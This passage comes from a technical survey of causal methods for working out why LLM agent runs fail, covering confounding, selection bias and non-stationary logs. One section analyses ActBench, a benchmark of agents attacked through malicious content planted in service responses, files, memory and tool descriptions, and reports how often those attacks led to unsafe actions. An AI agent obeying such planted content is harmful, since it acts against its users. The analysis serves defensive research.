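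5. Score each step by its estimated effect on the failure. Each arrow has a strength, taken from a linear regression. The algorithm multiplies the strengths along every path from the step to the outcome, adds up the paths and adjusts for context. If a step affects the next with strength 0.5, and that one affects the outcome with strength 0.8, the path contributes 0.4.

The final ranking combines this score with a confidence measure and a simulated estimate of how much a better version of the step would have helped.

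Ma and colleagues tested the framework on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs for which people marked the step that caused the failure. One part contains runs of 5 to 10 steps by automatically generated systems, and the other contains runs of up to 130 steps by systems that people designed. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method picked the marked step.

| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-crafted systems |
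|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| Best of three ways of having GPT-4o read the log | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |

This is a clear improvement, but the evidence for it is limited. Ma and colleagues used 80% of the benchmark for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves about 18 failures in the test set. Each failure therefore changes the score by more than five percentage points, and by more when the benchmark's two halves are scored separately. The framework was also worse than one of the GPT-4o methods at naming the responsible agent in the automatically generated systems (48.5% against 54.3%).

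Better accuracy also does not show that the graph is right. Removing the context vector reduced step accuracy on the automatically generated systems from 36.2% to 22.3%, which is below the best GPT-4o method. But a trained network can use the vector to improve its predictions by learning which kinds of steps people tend to mark, whether or not the graph's arrows are correct. All 184 runs failed, so a regression on these runs alone cannot estimate how any step affects the chance of failure. The main text does not explain where the necessary variation in outcomes comes from.

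A second experiment tested whether the diagnoses helped repair failed runs. For each of 50 failed runs, GPT-4o read the framework's account of what had gone wrong and rewrote the faulty step, for instance by changing a search for "Oscar-winning films" to one for films that won in 2023. The agents then continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change.

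This is stronger evidence than the accuracy scores because someone changed a step and observed the result. But it comes from rerunning the agents, not from their logs. The targeted repair also differed from the random changes both in where it was made and in how sensible it was, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Asking GPT-4o to improve a randomly chosen step would have shown how much the location mattered.

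### The consistency theorem and the reversed arrows

Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that CDC-MAS recovers the true causal structure given enough data. The theorem assumes the causal Markov condition, causal faithfulness and "contextual sufficiency". Contextual sufficiency replaces the usual assumption that there are no hidden common causes. In effect, it requires the context vector to contain everything needed to account for any that exist.

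This is a strong assumption, because the network calculates the vector from recorded information, and Ma and colleagues give examples of influences that nobody records, such as fluctuations in the performance of outside services. They argue that these influences leave signs in the run, but such signs help only as far as they reveal the influence. Slow responses may suggest that the shop's database is overloaded without showing how badly, and conditioning on such an imperfect signal leaves some of the false correlation in place, just as the faulty document labels did. The theorem also describes what happens as data from one system grow without limit, whereas the benchmark's 184 failures come from 127 different systems.

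The part of the framework that finds the responsible agent has a more basic problem. It relies on performance causal inversion, the principle that causes run in the opposite direction to data. Ma and colleagues explain it with agent A, which collects data, and agent B, which analyses the data. If A supplies bad data, B's analysis fails, so A's performance is the cause and B's is the effect.

In this example, A causes B, and data also flows from A to B. The formal definition contradicts this explanation because it reverses every data arrow, so that it points from B to A. Applied to the refund agent, the definition would make the refund a cause of the document search that preceded it.

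Reversing the arrows raised accuracy from 40.7% to 48.5% for agents and from 28.1% to 36.2% for steps. This may be because reversed arrows make it easier to trace a failure back to its sources. If so, the arrows guide a search, and the formulas that treat them as causal effects are unjustified.

The same part of the framework weights each agent by its Shapley value, a game theory measure of the agent's average contribution across all the groups of agents that could have worked on the task. A log records the outcome for only one group, the full team, so the other outcomes have to be simulated.

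### Graphs taken from the execution record

Another approach skips statistical discovery and builds the graph from what the software did. *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) connects consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to their recipients, and data to the steps that used them. The program then works backwards from the error to collect every step that leads to it, and ranks those steps.

On 550 artificial failures, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. Features describing a step's position achieved 87.3% by themselves, while those describing its connections achieved 34.5%, so most of this success did not come from tracing causes. Wang had placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, and argues that early decisions do disproportionate damage in real systems too. That is plausible, but the benchmark is not evidence for it, because Wang chose the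 proportion.

It is also unclear what the position score, an average of four features, measures. A step's distances from the start and the end always add up to the same total. In a simple chain of steps, its depth in the graph and its distance from the error also add up to a constant. The published formula would therefore give every step in a simple chain the same score, so either the ranking depends on small departures from a chain or the code differs from the formula.

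*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a technique from conventional debugging called backward slicing. In its system, STRACE, a language model reads the agent's source code and lists which modules use each other's output and which decide whether others run. STRACE then works back from the failure and discards every step that could not have affected it. If the shop had a second agent writing advertisements at the same time, and nothing passed between the two agents, STRACE would discard all the advertising steps.

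Slicing can show from a single log that a step with no route to the failure did not cause it. This holds only if the graph includes every route, and a model reading the code might miss a shared file or memory. The steps that remain are only possible causes, and when one agent keeps everything in its context, almost every step remains. Slicing would keep the refused database call in the refund run, even though in that invented case the refusal made no difference.

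STRACE has a language model choose among the remaining steps. It also pools runs to calculate how often the task fails when a given module reports an error. That figure is only an association, because a module may report errors mostly on hard tasks that would have failed anyway. The results are still useful for improving agents. Chang and colleagues used them to rewrite the instructions of an agent that produces machine-checked proofs about software, and its success rate rose from 42.5% to 58.5%, compared with 47.2% for the best competing method. Better instructions can prevent failures even if some diagnoses of past failures are wrong.

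In other systems, a language model also draws the causal arrows. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) uses one to list the errors in a run, connect them with arrows such as "causes" and "amplifies", and estimate whether fixing each error would have prevented the failure, without testing the fixes. The model can dismiss an anomaly as harmless, but a valid graph must have a path from every error to the failure, so anything the model classes as an error is automatically treated as a contributing cause.

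To evaluate the system, Yang and colleagues had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, revise graphs of 150 failed runs until neither objected, and kept the 100 on which both agreed. These graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 for similarity to graphs drawn by human experts. The score measures agreement between readers of the same logs, who can all accept the same plausible but wrong explanation.

Some designs treat a model-drawn graph more cautiously. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) checks the model's division of a run into subtasks against the log to catch invented subtasks. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the diagnosing model uses the graph to navigate the log and can open the original entries behind each node. *SIRCA* (2026) adds "static interventions", in which a language model judges the effect of a change without running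 the agent again. These judgements are predictions and may be accurate, but Wu and colleagues found that language models' causal judgements shift with word order, redundant text and the position of names. Two logs of the same events could therefore produce different graphs.

### Evidence from microservices

Few agent benchmarks can show whether a causal graph is correct. There is better evidence from microservices, which are small programs that call one another to run an application such as an online shop. Researchers can deliberately overload one service, record what happens across the system, and check whether a method identifies that service.

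Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine causal discovery methods on simulated data with known graphs. They scored each method from 0 to 1, penalising both false and missing arrows. No method scored above 0.54 with its default settings. On one family of graphs, the PC algorithm's score fell from 0.49 with 10 variables to 0.38 with 50. All the methods had trouble determining the direction of arrows.

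The researchers then tested 21 methods for finding the faulty service. The table shows some of the results for services with an overloaded processor. A score of 1 means the method always ranked the faulty service first.

| Method | Shop with 12 services | Ticket system with 64 services |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Graph from PC, then a ranking of its nodes | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Graph from FCI, then a ranking of its nodes | 0.22 | 0.00 |
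| CausalRCA (graph from a neural network) | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| NSigma (before-and-after comparison, no graph) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| NSigma, with the time of the fault wrong by 60 seconds | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| BARO (before-and-after comparison, no graph) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| BARO, with the time of the fault wrong by 60 seconds | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In the study, most methods that built a graph with a standard discovery algorithm did about as well as chance. The most reliable method, BARO, checks which measurements changed most when the trouble began, without building a graph.

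Simple methods may have done well partly because the tests were easy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) that the faulty service usually had the most obvious symptoms in existing benchmarks. They built a harder benchmark by injecting 9,152 faults into a ticket system with 50 services. Only 1,430 of the faults noticeably affected users, partly because many of the others were in code that never ran. Similarly, an error in an agent's log may not have contributed to the failure that followed.

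On those 1,430 cases, the 11 published methods ranked the right service first 21% of the time on average. The best reached 37%. CausalRCA scored 22%, below the 28% for a simple rule that picks the service with the most alerts.

Short records make causal discovery less reliable. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) used half-hour windows with about 30 readings of each measurement. PC, FCI, LiNGAM and Granger causality, which tests whether one series helps predict another, all did worse than picking the largest anomaly. Knowing which kind of data to examine mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The largest-anomaly rule ranked the right component in its top three in 64.3% of cases when the researchers specified the kind of data, and in 14.3% when they did not.

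Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, couldn't run one method's causal discovery stage on data from the same benchmark because the data had more measured variables than time points. Agent logs can easily have the same problem, with dozens of features per step and only a few comparable runs.

They also found that the choice of variables could reverse a result. They tested two methods that use causal graphs, CIRCA and RCD, on faults in a demonstration shop. CIRCA scored 32 percentage points higher than RCD when both used a summary table of measurements, but RCD scored 10 points higher when both used the detailed table behind it. Methods without graphs were also sensitive to the choice of variables. BARO's first choice, for example, was right in 85% of cases in one dataset from that shop, but in only 7% of cases in a later dataset that also recorded disk activity.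 In 81 of the 90 later cases, it ranked the database's disk activity first, whatever the actual fault. An analyst who turns transcripts into columns makes many such choices, usually without injected faults to reveal a bad one.

Some newer methods have done better. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery* presents a method that learns part of the causal graph from data recorded before the failure, then calculates how probable each candidate cause is. The paper reports the best accuracy to date on three demonstration systems. *Bridging the Delay* describes a method that allows for the time an effect takes to spread. The correct cause was among this method's top five candidates in 88.3% of cases, 21.8 percentage points more than for its closest competitor. Alibaba uses the method in production.

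Microservices have advantages for causal discovery that most agents lack. Monitoring software records numerical measurements from them continuously, and they usually run normally for a long time before a failure. Agent logs do have a clearer order of events, which settles the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. The newer methods succeeded in conditions closest to those of an agent that handles thousands of similar refunds a day. When an agent fails on a task it has never attempted before, these methods have no period of normal operation to learn from.

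## Causes that the log does not contain

Most of the methods so far assume that the log records every factor that influences two or more of its variables. Agent logs often leave out one such factor, the difficulty of the task. A hard task can change what the agent does and make it more likely to fail, so the agent's actions will predict failure even if they don't cause it.

### Hard tasks and web searches

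Take an invented research agent that answers customers' questions. Half of its tasks are hard. It searches the web in 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones. It fails in 60% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, whether or not it searches. In 1,000 typical runs, the numbers are:

| Task | Web search | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 400 | 240 |
| Hard | No | 100 | 60 |
| Easy | Yes | 100 | 10 |
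| Easy | No | 400 | 40 |

The log records whether the agent searched and whether it failed, but not how hard the task was. The agent searched more often on hard tasks, and it also failed more often on them. As a result, 250 of the 500 runs with a search failed (50%), compared with 100 of the 500 without one (20%). The overall failure rate would stay at 35% whether the operator forced the agent to search in every run or forbade searching. An analyst who saw only the log might still conclude that searching does harm, perhaps because web pages distract the agent. Neither timestamps nor more runs would expose the mistake.

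Now suppose that searching helps:

| | Failures with search | Failures without search |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 60% | 70% |
| Easy tasks | 8% | 10% |
| All runs in the log | 49.6% | 22% |
| Operator forces or forbids search in every run | 34% | 40% |

Searching makes failure less likely on both hard and easy tasks, yet across the whole log, runs with a search fail more than twice as often as runs without one. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 80% of the runs with a search are hard tasks, compared with 20% of the runs without one. The last row gives hard and easy tasks equal weight because each makes up half of the agent's work. Switching off web search would raise the failure rate from its current 35.8% to 40%, but an operator who relied on the log's overall failure rates would expect it to fall to about 22%.

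The same problem affects real benchmarks. *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email tasks, compares success rates between tasks with different features, such as the number of tool calls the agent made. It warns that the kind of task and the available tools can confound these comparisons, and that the number of calls an agent made can differ from the number the task required.

### What FCI can recover

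FCI, or Fast Causal Inference, is a version of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. Its output uses several kinds of line:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and a hidden factor affects both |
| X ∘→ Y | Y does not cause X. Either X causes Y, or a hidden factor affects both, or both are true |
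| X ∘–∘ Y | The data do not settle the relationship |

Go back to the case in which searching has no effect, and suppose the log has two more columns. One records which of two system prompts the agent received. The operator assigned them at random, and the second prompt makes the agent search more often but has no other effect. The other column records outages of a service that the agent uses to deliver its answer. An outage makes failure more likely but comes too late to affect searching. FCI begins with the same steps as PC, except that each line starts with a circle at both ends:

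1. Remove the lines between independent variables. The prompt is independent of failures and outages, and outages are independent of searching. This leaves three lines: prompt to search, search to failure, and failure to outage.
2. Look for common effects. The prompt and failure are independent without conditioning on search, so both lines that meet at search get an arrowhead there. Search and outages are independent without conditioning on failure, so both lines that meet at failure get an arrowhead there.

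The result is: prompt ∘→ search ↔ failure ←∘ outage.

FCI has detected an unrecorded cause of both searching and failure. If searching affected failure, the prompt that makes the agent search more would change the failure rate, and it doesn't. Nor do outages change how often the agent searches, as they would if failure affected searching. Glymour and colleagues use the same pattern of four variables to explain the algorithm. PC would reach a contradiction here, because its rules would point the arrow between searching and failure both ways.

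The circles mark what FCI leaves undecided. As far as the data show, the prompt might affect searching, or a hidden factor might affect both. Glymour and colleagues note that no algorithm that relies only on independences can distinguish these cases. But the operator knows that the prompts were random, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that analysts can supply such knowledge by requiring or forbidding particular marks. The circle at the outage is harder to remove, since heavy traffic might cause both outages and failures. FCI also doesn't identify the hidden factor as task difficulty. According to *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023), it cannot determine how many hidden factors a group of variables shares.

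Some patterns rule out a hidden cause. In the refund data that included the search index, ambiguous requests and wrong refunds were independent given the document. A hidden factor affecting both the document and the refund would have made them dependent given the document, so FCI would exclude such a factor and draw a plain arrow from document to refund. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) calls such an arrow "visible". FCI's other arrows do not rule out a hidden common cause. Even a visible arrow depends on causal faithfulness, because the imaginary deck of cards that set all the refund variables at once would produce the same independence by coincidence.

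FCI is less informative about the research agent if searching helps. Suppose the agent searches in 70% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones with the first prompt, and in 90% and 30% with the second. The failure rates are then 36.4% with the first prompt and 35.2% with the second. Because the prompt now affects failure through searching, FCI keeps a line between the prompt and failure. It can conclude only search ∘→ failure, which means that searching affects failure, a hidden factor affects both, or both are true. This result also doesn't show whether searching helps or harms.

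With too few runs, FCI would get this case wrong. Reliably detecting a difference between 36.4% and 35.2% takes about 25,000 runs with each prompt. In a smaller log, the prompt and failure would probably appear independent. FCI would then draw search ↔ failure, which means that searching has no effect on failure.

*Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, 2026) applies FCI to software faults. The method combines measurements from before and during a failure, runs FCI on them, and ranks each measurement by how much its behaviour changed given its possible causes. If the resulting graph doesn't determine the size of that change, the method calculates a range.

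Such ranges can be wide, as they are for the research agent. In the case where searching helps, 24.8% of all runs include a search and fail, and 50% include no search. If the agent had searched in every run, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 24.8%, if none of the runs without a search would have failed, to 74.8%, if all of them would have. If it had never searched, the rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 61%. The true rates, 34% with searching and 40% without, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges alone don't show whether searching helps. A causal graph can narrow the ranges.

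Caetano and colleagues score a measurement by comparing the ends of its range during normal operation with those during the failure. If the two ranges are the same, the score is zero, however much the component changed. This may be one reason for their uneven results on memory leaks in a demonstration shop. The method ranked the right cause first in every case for the shopping-cart service, in 60% of cases for the catalogue and order services, in 20% for payments and in none for user accounts. BARO, which uses no graph, reached 80% for payments. All the percentages are multiples of 20, which suggests about five cases per service.

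### When the choice of logs creates the correlation

Operators often keep only some of their logs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, describes tail sampling, in which a system decides whether to keep a trace after checking all or most of it. One suggested use is to keep every trace that contains an error.

Suppose the operator of the research agent keeps a run's log only if the run failed or the agent searched the web, because the security team reviews outside access. As before, searching has no effect on failure. The operator keeps the logs of all 500 runs with a search, of which 250 failed, and of the 100 failed runs without one. The logs of the 400 successful runs without a search are missing. In the remaining logs, 50% of the runs with a search failed, compared with 100% of those without. Searching now appears to halve the failure rate, whereas in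 the full log it appeared to raise the rate.

Recording task difficulty would not solve this problem. Among hard tasks in the remaining logs, 60% of runs with a search failed, compared with 100% of runs without one. Among easy tasks, the figures are 10% and 100%. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* says that the way people enter a medical study can similarly distort its results, even after researchers have dealt with confounding.

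The distortion arises because searching and failing both affect whether the operator keeps the log. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because in a causal diagram the arrows from the two causes "collide" at the variable that determines selection. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a study limited to hospital patients can find a negative correlation between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that selecting on a later consequence of the collider has a similar effect. An operator who keeps logs only when customers complain therefore has the same problem, since customers complain about some failures and not others.

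The operator can correct for selection by also keeping a random tenth of the other runs and recording the sampling rate. The logs would then include about 40 of the 400 successful runs without a search. Counting each of them ten times brings the failure rate for runs without a search back to 20%. This correction removes the selection bias but not the confounding by difficulty, and it works only if every kind of run has some known chance of entering the logs. The complete version of FCI can sometimes mark selection with an undirected line, according to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), but it cannot recover the missing runs.

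### Faults and heavy load on the servers

Hidden causes can also lie outside the task and the agent. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of erratic answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
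- A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A compiler bug, also on TPUs, interfered with how Haiku 3.5 selected likely next words for almost two weeks.

A customer's log would have contained the odd answers but not the server, chip or compiler behind them. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints, in Anthropic's words, "didn't point to any single cause".

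The routing error was especially likely to mislead anyone looking for causes within a run. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that routing was "sticky", meaning that an affected session stayed affected. Suppose the error affects 10% of sessions. In those sessions, the agent has a 30% chance of making a mistake at step 2 and, independently, a 30% chance of making one at step 9. In all other sessions, both chances are 2%. Across all sessions, about 20% of runs with a mistake at step 2 will also have one at step 9, compared with about 4% of other runs. The early mistake seems to make the later one about five times as likely, although correcting the early mistake would not make the later one any less likely.

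Anthropic had far more information than its customers and still took weeks to find the faults. Its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one problem with Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), is that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The conversations engineers could most easily examine were therefore a selected sample, though Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

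In spring 2026, complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes had each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, while the models had not changed.

Heavy server load could also mislead investigators, by making technical errors look like bad strategy. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The villagers won 39% of games when the players received running estimates of one another's roles, and 20.5% when they did not. But if the games without estimates had run at busier times, load could have caused part of this difference. Under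 load, calls to the model may fail, and the software then substitutes a safe move. These failures may hurt the villagers more, because a witch on their side may lose a turn, while another werewolf can make up for a teammate's failed call.

Gao and colleagues logged failed calls, retries and the number of games running at once, and repeated 100 games under high load. No model calls failed under high or low load, so failed calls do not explain the difference, but load could still affect the games in other ways. The villagers won 30% of the high-load games, although chance could explain the gap between 30% and 39%.

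### An attack channel that reflected the benchmark

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a striking pattern in a dataset can come from its design. They analysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs based on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and one in which an attacker has planted malicious content. They looked for the channel that delivered the content that led to unsafe actions, and could classify it for 266 pairs.

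| | Responses from outside services | Local files, memory and tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task pairs | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of all successful attacks | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Attacked runs with a known point of first exposure | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Unsafe actions among those runs | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| Task failures in the harmless versions | 13.5% | 8.8% |

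An attack through a service response was hardly more likely to succeed than one through another channel. Service responses carried 84.9% of successful attacks, but they were also the channel in 84.6% of the tasks.

Adjusting for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack did not reveal a clear difference either. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so attacks through service responses could have anywhere from about a third lower odds of success than attacks through local sources to twice the odds. The difference was hard to estimate partly because only one attack method used both channels, with 195 task pairs for service responses and just 12 for local sources.

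Selection could also have misled the researchers. They had to find where each agent encountered malicious content before they could study its response, and this was often impossible for local sources. Among the runs where they found that point, local attacks appear more effective, reversing the original order. The excluded runs matter, however, because between 35% and 40% of them also ended in unsafe actions.

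The harmless versions of the tasks contain no attack, so how an attack is delivered cannot affect agents' results on them. Yet agents failed more often on the harmless versions of tasks whose attacked versions used service responses, so the two groups of tasks already differed in some other way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp concluded that the data could not show an effect of the channel in either direction.

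### Recording more, adjusting and testing sensitivity

The most direct defence against hidden causes is to record more in the agent's log, such as the server and region, the load, the software versions, an estimate of task difficulty made before the run, and the reason for keeping the log. But an operator can record only the factors it can see and knows to look for. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's customers could not have logged a routing error that Anthropic had not yet discovered.

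Once the log contains a common cause, the analyst can adjust for it by comparing runs that share the same value and then averaging over all tasks:

P(failure | do(search)) = Σ P(failure | search, difficulty) × P(difficulty)

The sum covers hard and easy tasks. If searching helps, it correctly gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 8% = 34% with searching and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% without.

The calculation works only if the analyst has measured all the common causes well. Suppose a language model rates the difficulty of each task and is wrong 20% of the time. Adjusting for its ratings gives failure rates of 45.5% with searching and 26.8% without. Searching still appears harmful, and the adjustment has removed only about a quarter of the bias. Adjustment also needs comparable runs with and without searching. If the agent searched in every hard task, the log would contain no evidence of how hard tasks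 turn out without searching.

Adjusting for too many variables can also cause errors. If searching helps by giving the agent better information, comparing only runs with equally good information would hide the benefit. Adjusting for a common effect, such as whether the operator kept the log, would create a false association. The analyst therefore needs to know something about the causal graph before choosing what to adjust for.

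Comparing repeated runs of the same task avoids having to measure its difficulty. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task and found that agents retried a tool that had just failed after about 47% of errors in both groups, so the decision to retry probably didn't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. But matching by task doesn't account for factors that vary between attempts, such as a faulty server, which could make an agent both use unusual tools and fail. Randomly assigning searches would deal with both kinds of factor, but the operator has to do this before the runs.

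If the hidden factor remains unrecorded, the analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. In the first version of the research agent, failures were 2.5 times as common in runs with a search. Suppose searching has no effect and a single yes-or-no factor explains the difference. A factor that doubles the failure rate is too weak, because failures would be only twice as common even if every run with a search had it and no other runs did. A factor that triples the failure rate would have to be present in at least 75% of the runs with a search, even if no other runs had it. A factor that multiplies the rate by six, as task difficulty does here, could explain the result if it were present in 80% of the runs with a search and 20% of the others.

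This kind of sensitivity analysis can make a hidden cause implausible if the cause would have to be stronger than the analyst can reasonably imagine. It does not show whether such a cause exists, and several weaker factors may together have the same effect. It also helps little with the research agent, because hard tasks could easily fail six times as often as easy ones.

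## Systems that change while they are being logged

Task difficulty is one hidden cause that varies between runs. Others arise because the agent itself changes while the logs build up. Between runs, a provider may update the model, an operator may edit the prompt or replace a tool, and new users may send different requests. Within a run, the context grows, earlier mistakes stay in it, and software may replace old messages with a summary. Both kinds of change are forms of non-stationarity and violate the assumption that one unchanging system produced all the data.

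### Two versions in one log

Suppose an agent has a summariser, a tool that shortens long documents. Version A of the agent uses it in 20% of runs and fails in 10%. Version B uses it in 80% of runs and fails in 30%. Within each version, the agent fails equally often with and without the summariser. The log contains 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Summariser | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
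|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| A | No | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| B | Yes | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| B | No | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both | Yes | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| Both | No | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

In the pooled log, runs with the summariser fail almost twice as often as runs without it, but removing it would not prevent any failures. Something else in the update, perhaps a weaker model, made version B worse. The version is a common cause of summariser use and failure, just as task difficulty was for web searches. Version is easier to adjust for than difficulty, because all runs in a given period use the same version and the operator often knows the date of the update.

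The analyst could remove the false association by studying each version separately. But each analysis would then have fewer runs, and the analyst could no longer compare versions to see what the update changed.

### Using the change as evidence

*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents CD-NOD, a method that pools the data from all versions or dates. It adds a column, C, for the version or date. Like the PC algorithm, it then removes the line between any two variables that are independent, or independent given other variables. If a variable still has a line to C, its own mechanism changed. Summariser use and failure both depend on the version, so both keep their lines to C. They are independent of each other given the version, so the method removes the line between them. This result is correct, because the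 update changed both summariser use and failure, and neither affects the other.

A change can also show which way an arrow points. Timestamps usually settle this for single steps, but some columns describe a whole run. Suppose the analyst records whether a run had many tool errors and whether its context grew long. Errors could lengthen the context because the agent keeps retrying, or a long context could cause errors because the agent loses track of details. Then an update makes one of the tools less reliable:

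| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with many errors | 20% | 60% |
| Runs with a long context | 30% | 50% |
| Long context, among runs with many errors | 70% | 70% |
| Long context, among runs with few errors | 20% | 20% |
| Many errors, among runs with a long context | 47% | 84% |
| Many errors, among runs with a short context | 9% | 36% |

If errors lengthen the context, the update changed only the error rate. If long contexts cause errors, the update must have changed both how often contexts grow long and how often errors follow, by exactly the amounts that leave the 70% and 20% unchanged. That would be an unlikely coincidence, so CD-NOD draws the arrow from errors to context length.

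CD-NOD relies on the principle that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect tend to change independently. When both change, it measures, for each possible causal direction, how closely changes in the supposed cause track changes in the supposed mechanism, and chooses the direction in which they are less related. This requires many versions of the system, because two versions provide only one change in the cause and one in the mechanism.

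Huang and colleagues assume that any hidden common cause stays fixed within a version or varies smoothly over time. Task difficulty violates this assumption because it differs between runs of the same version. They show that a change can still reveal the causal direction if it affects only one of the two mechanisms. For example, if an update changes only how errors arise, and contexts then become longer, errors must affect context length, even if hard tasks also increase both. If the update changes both mechanisms, the direction remains unknown.

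*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) offers a more general framework. The analyst pools all the data and adds columns for the circumstances of each run, such as the model version, the prompt version and the server region. An existing algorithm then searches for a causal graph under extra assumptions about these columns, including that nothing in a run affects its circumstances and that no hidden factor affects both. If the algorithm is FCI, the other variables can have hidden common causes, such as task difficulty.

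Mooij and colleagues give the example of whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. Suppose a government bans some games, and both playing time and aggression fall. If the ban does not help predict aggression once playing time is known, then playing affects aggression and no hidden trait explains the correlation. Analyzing the periods before and after the ban separately would miss this, because the evidence comes from comparing them.

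### Bundled changes, drift and feedback from operators

These methods are unreliable when two changes happen at the same time. In another example from Mooij and colleagues, an experimenter flips a coin to divide plants into two groups, gives one group sugar dissolved in water, and gives the other nothing. The first group grows faster. Even with random assignment, an analyst who records only the sugar would conclude that sugar makes plants grow, when the water could be the cause.

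When an agent release combines a new model with a new prompt, the version column can show that the release raised the failure rate, but not which change did. Separate columns for the model and the prompt help only if some runs had one change without the other. The 2022 paper *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* assumes that few mechanisms change between environments, which is doubtful for a large release.

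Changes made for a common reason also undermine the principle of independent change. For example, engineers who install a tool with longer output might also raise the context length limit. The tool's output and the way the agent handles it would then change together, and CD-NOD might not be able to determine the direction of the arrow.

Gradual drift causes a different problem because the change has no single date. Suppose the agent moved steadily from version A's percentages to version B's over a month, perhaps because its users changed, but kept the same version number. The pooled log would show failure in 22% of runs with the summariser and 18% of runs without it, and adjusting for the version would not remove this false association. Splitting the month into halves would reduce the gap from four percentage points to about one. Shorter periods would reduce it further but leave fewer runs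 in each.

CD-NOD can use the date instead of a version number, but *SpaceTime* (2025) points out that the change must then be a smooth function of time, which an unrecorded update in the middle of the month would not be. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) presents Regime-PCMCI, which tries to infer from the data when the system switched between states. In simulations in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025), Regime-PCMCI sometimes did well with little data but got worse with more, because it had assigned some data to the wrong state and larger samples made the resulting false correlations easier to detect.

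Operators also change agents because of failures, which breaks the rule that nothing in a run affects its circumstances. Mooij and colleagues compare this to a doctor who examines a patient before choosing a treatment. Suppose an agent fails in 30% of runs in weeks with hard tasks and 10% in other weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common and occur at random. The operator edits the prompt after every hard week. Even if the edits do nothing, the failure rate will average 20% in the week after an edit, down from 30%, so the edits will seem to work. If hard weeks instead come in long stretches, the new prompts will be used mostly when tasks are hard and may seem harmful.

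CD-NOD would not reveal this mistake, because it always points arrows away from the version column. The framework of Mooij and colleagues lets the analyst drop that rule, but the analyst can then draw fewer firm conclusions. Operators can help by recording why they made each change as well as when.

### Change within a run

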